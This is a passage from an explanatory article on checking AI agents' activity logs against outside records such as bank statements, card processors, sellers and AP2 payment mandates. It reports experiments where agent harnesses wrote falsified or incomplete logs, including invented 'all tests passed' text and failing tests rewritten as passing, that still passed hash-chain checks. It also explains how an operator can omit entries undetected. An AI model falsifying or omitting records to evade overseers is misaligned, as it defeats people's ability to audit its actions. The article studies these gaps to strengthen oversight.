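# Checking AI agents' activity logs against the records of counterparties, banks, payment processors and API providers

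## Agent logs, outside records and what it means to reconcile them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as making payments, placing orders, sending messages or calling online services. The harness is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, and it usually writes the log of what happened. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and controls the harness. An overseer is anyone who must later check what the agent did without having been there, such as a business owner, an auditor, a bank or a regulator.

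The agent log is a problem for the overseer because it comes from the side whose conduct is in question. For some actions, another party also keeps a record, and the overseer can compare the two. Accountants do this with bank statements and call it reconciliation. It means comparing two separate records of the same activity in both directions and explaining every difference.

### One purchase, four records

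Suppose a small firm has an agent that orders its office supplies. On March 2 the agent orders ten boxes of printer paper from an online stationer for $86.40 and pays with the firm's card. Four parties make some record of the purchase.

| Writer | Entry for the paper order |
| --- | --- |
| Harness | Agent's identifier, name of the ordering tool, ten boxes, $86.40, March 2 at 10:02, the stationer's reply with an order number |
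| Stationer | Order number, items, price, delivery address |
| Card processor | Card or token, merchant, amount, time of approval |
| Bank | Stationer's name, $86.40, transaction date |

The stationer is the counterparty, the party on the other side of the agent's action. The card network is the payment rail, the system that moves the money. The last three rows are outside records because the operator doesn't control any of the parties that write them.

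The bank's row gives little detail, and real statements don't give much more. The IRS, the US tax authority, accepts a credit card statement as proof of payment if it shows the amount, the payee's name and the transaction date. It also warns that proof of payment alone does not entitle a business to a deduction, and tells owners to keep the invoice or sales slip too. Likewise, the card statement here can show that $86.40 went to the stationer, but not that the money bought paper.

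The harness's row can hold much more. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for software logs, has separate fields for a tool call's identifier, its arguments (here the item, quantity and price) and its result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, lists the usual contents of today's logs as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a sample entry for an imaginary agent that emails documents. The entry records the agent and its version, the user the agent acts for, the tool, the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, the permission relied on and the time to the second. It also includes a correlation identifier, a label that lets a reader find the same event in another party's log.

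Not every proposed standard requires that much. Munoz summarizes the audit minimum in one internet draft on agent identity: the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action and whether the system allowed it, a timestamp and correlation identifier, and some security states. Zhao objects that the minimum fields in a September 2026 draft on the same subject cover the action but leave out the arguments that determine its effect, such as a recipient. A log of the paper order that met only such a minimum could contain "order placed, 10:02" with no quantity or price, leaving an overseer little to compare with a card statement.

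The result field contains the stationer's reply as the harness copied it, so the order number in the agent log is the harness's entry, not the stationer's.

### Double-entry bookkeeping and its blind spot

The firm's own books will probably record the paper twice. Double-entry bookkeeping enters every transaction as a debit to one account and a credit to another. In the IRS's example, a $780 rent payment is a debit to rent expense and a credit to cash. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, and if they don't, someone has to find the error. If the bookkeeper enters the paper as $86.40 under office supplies and $68.40 under cash, the totals differ by $18.

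This works because a mistake usually affects only one of the two entries. It misses errors that leave the totals equal, and aCOWtancy's *ACCA FA Syllabus E. Preparing A Trial Balance* lists several. Someone may leave out a transaction altogether, so that neither entry exists, or post an amount to the correct side of the wrong account. Two errors of $500 may also cancel each other out.

False entries can also balance. If someone debits office supplies and credits cash for paper that nobody ordered, the books still balance because the same person wrote both entries and could make them agree.

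An agent log has this weakness too. The harness writes both the tool call and the result, so as long as it is consistent with itself, the two will agree whether or not any order reached the stationer. Internal consistency is therefore a decent test for bugs but a poor one for honesty, which fits the experiments on falsified logs that Zhao cites.

### Bank reconciliation

Reconciling a bank account is fundamentally different because someone else keeps the second record. Penn State's textbook chapter *Bank Reconciliation* works through the example of a small business called Feeter Plumbing. At the end of July, the company's books show a balance of $32,760 and the bank statement shows $77,040. Nearly all of this large difference has an innocent explanation.

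The reconciliation starts with the bank's figure. The company dropped off a deposit of $34,300 after hours on July 31, so the bank had not yet recorded it. The company had also written two checks, for $9,620 and $10,000, that had not cleared. The bank had mistakenly taken $320 out of Feeter's account for a check that another customer wrote.

On the company's side, the bank had collected $60,000 for the company, plus $1,800 in interest, and the books had neither. A customer's check for $2,200 had bounced. The bank had charged $80 in fees. The company had made a mistake of its own as well, entering a $2,000 check as $1,760, which is $240 too little. With each item in its place:

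- Bank: 77,040 + 34,300 + 320 − 9,620 − 10,000 = 92,040
- Books: 32,760 + 60,000 + 1,800 − 2,200 − 240 − 80 = 92,040

Most of the original $44,280 gap arose because one party learned of a transaction before the other did, so the gap was weak evidence of anything. It is stronger evidence that both sides reach the same figure once every difference is explained.

The example also shows that the outside record can be wrong. A bank statement is still a useful check because any errors in it are unlikely to be the same as the company's, and the company could not quietly adjust it to suit its books. Auditors give such evidence more weight for roughly these reasons. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates US company audits, generally rates evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from internal company sources alone.

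Reconciliation is clerical work. The IRS tells business owners to compare their books with the bank's records every month, checking the deposits, matching each check by number and amount, and marking the checks that have cleared. They then correct the books for any items that appear only in the bank's records.

Comparing the two records takes two steps. Pairing means finding the entries that describe the same event, and matching means checking that their fields agree. A break is an entry with no pair, or a pair whose fields disagree. The two entries for Feeter's misrecorded check can be paired by check number, but their amounts don't match. The $80 in bank fees has no pair until the company enters it. Printed check numbers make pairing easy here, but an agent log and a card statement may have no number in common.

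### Occurrence and completeness

Auditors distinguish occurrence, which means that everything in the record happened, from completeness, which means that everything that happened is in the record. Everyday talk of an "accurate" log doesn't distinguish between the two. The PCAOB standard lists both among the assertions that a company's management makes, explicitly or implicitly, when it presents its accounts. The definition of occurrence from ACCA, an international accountancy body, also requires that the recorded events "pertain to the entity".

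A log can have occurrence or completeness without having both. An empty log has perfect occurrence because it contains no false entries, but it omits everything the agent did. A log that lists every purchase the agent made, plus a dozen it never made, is complete but fails on occurrence.

The two properties need tests that run in opposite directions. Suppose the agent log for March lists paper, toner and a desk lamp, and the card statement for that month lists paper, toner and an office chair. Both have three entries, so counting them would not reveal a problem. An overseer who looks for each log entry on the statement will find no match for the lamp, and has to ask whether that purchase occurred. Looking for each statement entry in the log shows that the chair is missing, so the overseer has to ask whether the log is complete. The first test cannot find the chair because it only checks items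 that are in the log.

Auditing guidance draws the same distinction between occurrence and completeness. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), states that an auditor may test occurrence by selecting items from the reported figures and gathering evidence for them, and may test completeness by selecting items that ought to be in the figures and checking whether they are. For completeness, ACCA recommends starting with the underlying documents and checking them to the ledger.

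Let *A* be the purchases the agent actually made in March, *L* the purchases in its log and *R* the purchases in the outside record. Occurrence is the claim that the log contains only real purchases (*L* ⊆ *A*), and completeness is the claim that it contains all of them (*A* ⊆ *L*). The overseer can't observe *A* and can only compare *L* with *R*.

- If every log entry has a pair outside (*L* ⊆ *R*), and the outside record holds only real purchases by this agent (*R* ⊆ *A*), then *L* ⊆ *A*.
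- If every outside entry has a pair in the log (*R* ⊆ *L*), and the outside record misses none of the agent's purchases (*A* ⊆ *R*), then *A* ⊆ *L*.

So the test of occurrence depends on the outside record being truthful, and the test of completeness depends on it being exhaustive. A card statement is generally truthful, but it may not satisfy ACCA's extra condition, because an employee may have bought the chair on the same card. Zhao constructs a similar case for email, in which the firm's mail gateway shows four messages with attachments from the agent's account and the validly signed agent log shows three. Because a person may also have used the account, the fourth message does not by itself prove that the log left out an action by the agent.

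An exhaustive record is harder to get. A statement for one card stops being exhaustive once the agent can pay with a second card or store credit. For the claim that an agent logs every external action, Zhao's rule therefore requires two-way reconciliation against an independent record "that every relevant action must reach".

Coverage is the share of a stated class of actions that leaves an outside record good enough to pair with the log. It depends heavily on the class. Card purchases nearly always leave such a record, but many economically relevant actions involve no payment, such as when an agent changes the price on its operator's own website. Economically relevant actions are those that move money, create or change an obligation, or alter what someone buys, sells or produces.

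### Agents that pay, and a law that requires logs

Until recently most of this would have concerned pilot projects. On November 13, 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, buy things with a card the user has stored. According to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026), the user approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint check, and the store receives a substitute token instead of the card number. The approval reportedly creates a clear record that could help in a dispute. OpenAI, which also runs the agent, presumably holds that record. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that by December the company had extended purchases from its most expensive plan to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Meta's Muse and an agent called Instinct also buy with users'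 cards. Such purchases are still few, but payments executives quoted in Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* expect their number to grow materially.

Banks have responded mostly by avoiding the risk or shifting it to customers. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup moved to keep outside agents from acting in customers' accounts, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to treat every transaction an agent starts as one the customer authorized. Part of the worry, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), is that a bank's systems can't distinguish an agent that logs in with the customer's password from the customer. The bank will then have a good record of the payment, but nothing in it will show that an agent was involved.

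Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* says US law is largely settled between users and their banks, because a user who hands over credentials is generally responsible for what follows. It says the question is still open between the user and the platform that runs the agent when the agent allegedly exceeded its instructions. Wagner and Mushahwar, two lawyers who handle payment disputes, expect such cases to have plenty of records, but see the practical issue as whether anyone can authenticate the records, preserve them and link them to a specific transaction.

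European law will soon require some of these logs. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* ties the logging to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and those contents (periods of use, the reference database, matched inputs, and the people who verified results) are unrelated to payments.

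The duty applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarizes Annex III as covering fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that buys printer paper would not obviously fall under any of these fields.

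Zhao points out that even where the duty applies, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about the system or who should write them. A provider could comply by keeping a log even if no one else had a corresponding record.

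## What a log written by the agent's own software can prove

Developers who want to make an agent's log more credible usually protect it with cryptography that makes later changes detectable. This works well for entries that were accurate when written, but it doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start or actions that were never logged.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, its hash, which works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data that gives the same one. In a hash chain, each log entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, computes each row's hash from the previous hash, the row's number and the row's content:

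*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

Suppose the March log lists paper, toner and a desk lamp as entries 1 to 3, and someone later changes the price of the paper from $86.40 to $68.40. The hash of entry 1 changes, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will find the mismatch.

To hide an edit in a chained log, a forger has to recompute every entry after it. The operator can do this, but an intruder who can alter only single entries can't. According to its documentation, the chained log in *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, doesn't detect a rewrite by whoever controls the log. Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first two entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. A March log that stops before the lamp looks like the complete log of a month with less activity.

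A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this data. If the harness signs its log entries, outsiders can't forge them, but an operator who holds the secret key can remove entries and sign the log again.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* considers an attacker who takes over a machine that has already been keeping a log. The machine starts with a key that it shares with a trusted computer. After each entry, it replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who takes over at noon can't recover the morning's keys and forge its entries. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect what the machine writes after the takeover. An operator who runs the agent's harness has the intruder's control from the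 first entry, so the scheme protects none of the log from the operator.

The remaining tool is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries given to another party. The operator then can't change or remove any entry up to that point without creating a mismatch. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume an untrusted logger that writes and signs its own log, with outside auditors who collect its signed checkpoints. They stress that someone has to do the auditing, because the logger can freely alter any entry that is certain to go unchecked. The auditors also have to compare checkpoints with each other, since a dishonest logger can create a fork, showing two readers different logs that each have a valid chain.

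In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer adds by tampering with a simulated agent log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Their system seals the entries in batches of 100 by combining their hashes in pairs until one remains, then posts a 32-byte value for each batch to a public blockchain.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With sealed batches | With outside checkpoints |
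| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone failed only at the last entry, because there is no later entry to check it against. Posting checkpoints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a cheap blockchain network. At one entry per second, an operator would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before the next posting. A timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper, but both sides of a dispute must agree in advance to trust it.

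Few agent systems protect their logs against undetected tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log protection on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Settling claims from a checkpointed log

A checkpointed log is enough for some disputes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which an agent's provider backs promises about the agent with a deposit. Each promise must be checkable by a program, for example that the agent will pay only merchants on an approved list. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money under fixed rules, holds the deposit.

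After every record, the logging software signs the session's identifier, the number of records so far and a hash of all of them, and sends this to the user. By default, it also posts a checkpoint to the blockchain after ten new records or 30 seconds. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and puts up a bond. The provider then has three days to give the full log to an independent verifier. The contract pays the user if the log shows a violation, doesn't match the checkpoints or never arrives.

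Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of agent tasks. It found at least one violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained violations, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of the 298 runs without one. Many misses occurred because information such as the user's consent appeared only in conversation, and the log had no structured record of it. After the researchers changed two of the test setups to record more of this information in structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%. Blockchain fees were less than a cent per session.

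The design assumes that the provider installs the logging software unmodified at every point where the agent calls a tool, and that the resulting records are true. It explicitly excludes attacks that modify the harness. The assumption seems fair for a provider that runs its agent honestly but might be tempted to alter the log once a customer complains, though it's a poor one if the provider plans the deception in advance. If a forbidden payment bypassed the logging software, the log would still match every checkpoint and contain no violation, and the user would lose both the claim and the bond.

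### Three verdicts on a claim

Zhao describes this gap in general terms, starting with what an auditor may conclude. Take a claim that every action of some kind met a stated policy. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that a real action of that kind broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should hold it must be complete for the period.
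- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The earlier email case shows how the verdicts work. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval is a grant (a permission from an authorization server) that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The firm claims that every such email in March complied. The auditor has the agent log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

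The three logs agree for one email. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. This email complied, but that doesn't show that the others did. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and has no approval for that email, which contradicts the claim about the whole month.

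The server's log for the hour when a third email was sent disappeared in a storage migration. No surviving record shows a grant, but one may have existed, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. The verdict is also undecidable for the extra email that only the gateway recorded, because its sender is unknown. Zhao constructed the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method on a running agent.

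### The same-records lemma

The proofs treat the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party. They assume this party may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it didn't take. They also assume that independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all the records it produced. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

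**Lemma.** Suppose a claim is true in one world and false in another, but the records a sound rule uses to check it are the same in both. Then the rule returns "undecidable" in both worlds.

*Proof.* The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so the verdict has to be "undecidable".

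Suppose the office agent may spend up to $200 per order. It buys paper and toner, both under the limit, and the harness logs both orders. If the agent also bought a $900 chair and the harness didn't log it, the log would be identical. An overseer with only the log therefore can't support the claim that the agent kept to its limit, even if it did.

Zhao generalizes this in a corollary on coverage. If in every world the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing the independent records the rule uses, then a sound rule never returns "supported". That verdict is wrong if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the agent could have taken one more violating action and the audited party could have omitted it. The records would be the same but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies.

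A further corollary is that, under the same conditions, adding signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the operator's own entries still can't justify "supported". These measures can show integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, but not completeness. In the world with the chair, the harness signs the same two entries and the outside party holds the same hash, so every check passes.

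Approvals have the same problem. If only the audited party records that a person approved each action, its records could look the same even if nobody had.

A claim that every purchase followed the policy is much easier to refute than to support, because a single violation refutes it. If the policy requires approvals, the overseer can refute the claim with an authenticated record of one purchase by the agent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it, even if every other record is lost. To support the claim, the overseer has to rule out any unlogged purchases, which takes a complete independent record.

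The model makes fairly favorable assumptions about the audited party. If the operator can also invent entries, "supported" is no easier to reach but "contradicted" is harder, because the agent's own entry no longer proves that an action took place. Independent writers also make mistakes, as Feeter Plumbing's bank did with the $320 check. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server, so their records are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm.

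Numbering the entries doesn't reveal omissions if the harness assigns the numbers, because it can leave out an action and give the next number to the next action it logs. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, has separate witnesses count the events at points such as tool calls and messages between agents. An omitted event then leaves a gap, but only on channels that have a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their system. As future work, they suggest running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove which code it runs, which would make the recorder harder to bypass.

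### False logs that passed every check

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these limits on coding agents. It first used language models to audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The models had to cite a file and line for each verdict. They found no such record in any of the frameworks. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen had no such log. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed.

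The researchers then added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and made the harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This matches the integrity corollary's prediction and extends it to invented entries, which Zhao's model excludes.

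Careful reading didn't make up for the lack of a second record. The researchers copied 115 genuine records and altered each copy by removing one item, rewriting one or adding something false. They used only changes so subtle that a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered version when it saw both side by side. Readers then saw one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
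| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% overstates how well it detects alterations, because it also called two in five clean records altered. Newer models would probably do better on changes that leave some inconsistency, but they can't do better on an omission that leaves none, because the lemma applies to any reader. Neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell aider records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude judged seven of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek judged eight of the same 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones.

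The readers still identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that had backing beyond the agent's own words. An overseer who asks a model to review an agent log may therefore get a correct diagnosis along with unfounded confidence in the log.

Some records were incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent, and 19 runs had at least one gap. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies with several calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

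The harness refused most of these calls, so the gaps mainly concern what the model tried to do. In a purchasing agent, the same behavior could hide a rejected attempt to overspend, and no bank would have a record of it either. Such gaps were uncommon in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### Comparing the log with a second record

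Dai and colleagues found the dropped calls because they kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. One part of the ledger logged every message between the harness and the model, and the other logged each process the agent started and each file it changed. They compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, as in a bank reconciliation, to find omissions and false entries.

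The cleanest test used 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, and the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs. The two checks detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check, which looks for recorded items missing from the ledger, flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, all for calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. When the researchers compared each record with the ledger of a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so loose rules don't explain the absence of false flags.

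An earlier test shows why it matters to set the rules before reading the records. On 115 pairs of clean and altered records, the checks reported 109 alterations. But with only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance, the reverse check also flagged 37 of the clean records. That number fell to one only after they had read the records and added more exceptions, mostly for output that a harness legitimately saves but never sends to the model. In a later test of two more harnesses under the frozen rules, the checks flagged none of the 56 clean records and reported 52 of the 56 alterations.

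The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence did. The original check confirmed that a sentence appeared in the ledger but did not test whether an earlier entry had already used it. A log that lists one real purchase twice could pass a card-statement check with the same flaw.

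Dai and colleagues kept the ledger in a sandbox, a closed test environment, that they ran themselves, so it is weak evidence if the operator is dishonest. But they also retrieved the model supplier's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the supplier returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though these matched too.

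These results come from five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. No agent paid anyone, and no seller or bank kept a record, so the detection rates may not carry over to purchases. In one experiment that does bear on purchases, the researchers made a harness change failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the harness's log received them. The record of model traffic then contained the same false results as the harness's log. The process log still showed that the tests had failed, and it exposed all 11 cases with no false alarms on 14 honest runs. A model provider's copy could mislead an overseer about a purchase in the same way. If the harness sends the model a false message that an order went through, the provider will store that message even though the stationer never received the order.

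## What payment systems, sellers and API providers record about an agent's action

Sellers and payment companies handle the purchase itself rather than a harness's account of it, but each records only part of the purchase. For the $86.40 paper order, the bank has a record of the payment and the stationer has a record of the ten boxes. Perhaps nobody outside the firm knows the agent's instructions.

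### Card networks and issuers

A card purchase goes through authorization, clearing and settlement, which Visa (2024) covers in separate sections of its rulebook. At authorization, the merchant's bank asks the issuer (the bank that issued the card) to approve the charge. The issuer answers within seconds and records the amount, merchant, card number or token, time and approval code. At clearing, usually within a few days, the merchant's bank submits the final charge. At settlement, money moves between the banks.

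These records can differ without anyone making a mistake. If the stationer ships six boxes on March 3 and four a week later, it may submit charges of $51.84 and $34.56 against the one authorization, so a single order produces two statement lines. If the issuer declines the card, there is an authorization record but no statement line. An overseer checking for attempted overspending therefore needs more than the statement. Settlement records are the least detailed, because networks generally settle net totals that combine many customers' purchases.

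Most card records don't list the items bought. Records for some business cards do, but only if the merchant supplies the data. The ordinary fields also don't show whether an agent or a person used the card. US banks generally have to keep account records for five years, so the record will probably outlast any dispute about the purchase.

### Bank transfers

If the firm pays the stationer's invoice by bank transfer, the payment record may include a more useful field. Many banks exchange payment messages in ISO 20022, an international format for the payer's instruction, the messages between banks and the customer's statement. A payment message includes the two accounts, the amount, the date and an end-to-end reference of up to 35 characters. The payer chooses the reference, and the banks pass it on unchanged to the payee. A harness could put the stationer's order number there, and an overseer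 could then look for it in all three places. However, payers often leave the reference uninformative, and a printed statement may omit it.

A bank's record is good evidence of a payment's amount, accounts and date, because the bank moved the money. But the bank only copies the payment reference from what the payer enters. An operator could pay $900 for a chair and enter the number of an order for paper, and the bank's record would contain the wrong order number.

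Nor do the usual fields show whether an agent or a bookkeeper entered the payment.

### Sellers and their payment processors

The seller's order system normally holds the only outside record of what the agent ordered. The seller creates this record when accepting the order and updates it when shipping, delivering or refunding the goods. The record lists the items, quantities, prices, tax, delivery address and customer account. Sellers usually keep these records for several years, if only for tax purposes.

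The seller's payment processor keeps its own record of each attempted payment, including failed ones. The record contains a payment identifier, the amount, the card token and the result, and often an order number that the seller attached. The processor then typically deducts its fees and pays the seller a lump sum. The stationer's bank may therefore show one deposit for a whole day's sales, without listing the $86.40 separately.

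An agent that shops through an ordinary web browser may look like any other customer to the seller. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with the payment processor Stripe, gives agents a separate way to buy. For orders through ChatGPT, under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the seller creates a checkout session that holds the items, delivery details and payment information. Stripe says the seller's response must include a unique identifier for the session, so both sides share an identifier from the start.

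OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that the merchant calculates the tax, charges the card through its own processor, accepts or declines the order, and reports the outcome to ChatGPT. Stripe lists messages for order confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds among the protocol's main parts. For the payment, ChatGPT requests a token. According to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*, the request contains a payment method, an allowance that limits the token's use, a billing address, risk signals and metadata.

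A seller on this route knows that the order came through ChatGPT. It receives the buyer, delivery and payment details, but not the conversation in which the user asked for paper. The seller could confirm that the agent ordered ten boxes, but couldn't confirm that the user wanted ten rather than five.

### API and model providers

When an agent calls an online service, the provider's server typically logs the account or API key, the function called, the time, whether the call succeeded and some measure of usage. A shipping company's log might show that someone with a client firm's key bought a label at 10:04. The key identifies only the account, so if three agents and a programmer share it, the log doesn't show which of them bought the label.

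Billing records are less detailed. If an agent makes 400 calls in March at $0.002 each, the invoice may show only 400 calls and a total of $0.80. A harness log that left out one real call and included a made-up one would still match the invoice.

A model provider bills by the amount of text sent to and generated by its model, and may also store the messages. Those messages can show that the model tried to order paper, but not that the harness placed the order. Providers often delete message contents after weeks but keep billing totals for much longer, and some customers arrange for contents not to be stored. Dai and colleagues requested their own records and did not receive all of them.

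### What a settled payment leaves open

Suppose the bank statement has a line for $86.40 to the stationer. At least four histories fit that line:

- The agent ordered paper, as instructed, and the paper arrived.
- The agent ordered paper, but the stationer never sent it.
- The agent ordered a lamp that happened to cost the same.
- An employee placed the order with the firm's card.

Different events can leave the same line in a payment record, so the line alone can't show which of them happened. It is still useful for checking whether a payment was invented or inflated, because it shows that the money moved.

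A record that a payment was authorized doesn't show whether the agent followed its instructions. To a card issuer, authorization means that the issuer approved the charge. Under the US rules for consumer electronic transfers, a transfer counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent then goes beyond what the consumer intended, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's stated preferences, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The airline, card network and bank could all have accurate records of that booking, but none of them would have received the instruction in dispute.

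Delivery also needs its own evidence. US credit card rules let a consumer dispute a charge for goods that the seller failed to deliver as agreed, so even a settled payment may be reversed. The carrier may have a record of delivering a shipment of paper, but a paid API call is delivered in the server's reply, and the only record of that reply outside the agent's logs may be the seller's log.

### AP2's mandates and receipts

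Google's protocol for agent payments, AP2, is meant to record the instruction as well as the payment. It uses mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may buy the goods, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Descriptions of an earlier version, including PayPal's, list cart, intent and payment mandates instead.

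If the user is present, the paper order would go roughly as follows:

1. The stationer signs a checkout for ten boxes at $86.40 and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows them to the user for signing.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card credential. The provider checks it and releases the credential.
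4. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the stationer, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
5. The stationer returns a Checkout Receipt, and its payment processor returns a Payment Receipt.

A hash links the goods to the money. If *C* is the signed checkout, the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate both contain its hash:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(*C*)

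Anyone with *C* and both mandates can recompute the hash and confirm that the payment was for those ten boxes. UCP, a shopping protocol that AP2 is designed to work with, requires the Checkout Mandate to contain the merchant's full signed checkout, so the later signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature.

AP2's Payment Mandate must include the payee, the amount and the payment instrument. The Payment Receipt must include a status, a time, a payment identifier and a hash of the mandate. Confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network would let an overseer trace the approval to the ordinary card records, but the receipt doesn't have to include them.

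When the user is absent, the agent works under "open" mandates that set limits in advance, such as approved sellers, a maximum amount, a monthly frequency or a total budget. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, and the agent signs the final mandates with the matching secret key. If the office agent may spend $200 per order and tries to buy the $900 chair, the credential provider must return a receipt with an error. If someone outside the operator keeps a copy, that receipt would be evidence of an attempt that never appears on a bank statement.

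The agent's signature shows that someone used its key. It doesn't identify the model or the version of the harness, or show that the agent picked the product sensibly. The evidence of the user's consent varies in strength. AP2 lets verifiers accept a signature made with the user's own credential or by an agent provider on a trusted list, and its sample open mandate names an agent provider's key. When a provider signs, the company that runs the agent may also be vouching for the user's instruction.

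No single outside party is sure to have the full set of checkout and payment documents. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources for the checkout documents, and the shopping agent, credential provider, network and merchant's processor for the payment documents. Only the shopping agent is on both lists, though one company may play several roles. The current version of AP2 doesn't include an automatic way to request a Checkout Mandate by its transaction_id, though it says one would be very useful. It also doesn't set rules on how long to keep the documents. Wagner and Mushahwar suggest that companies ask whether their retention schedules cover mandates and agent logs.

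The Checkout Receipt records whether the merchant accepted or rejected the mandate. An overseer still needs a shipping or delivery record to know whether the paper arrived.

### Visa's and Mastercard's agent programs

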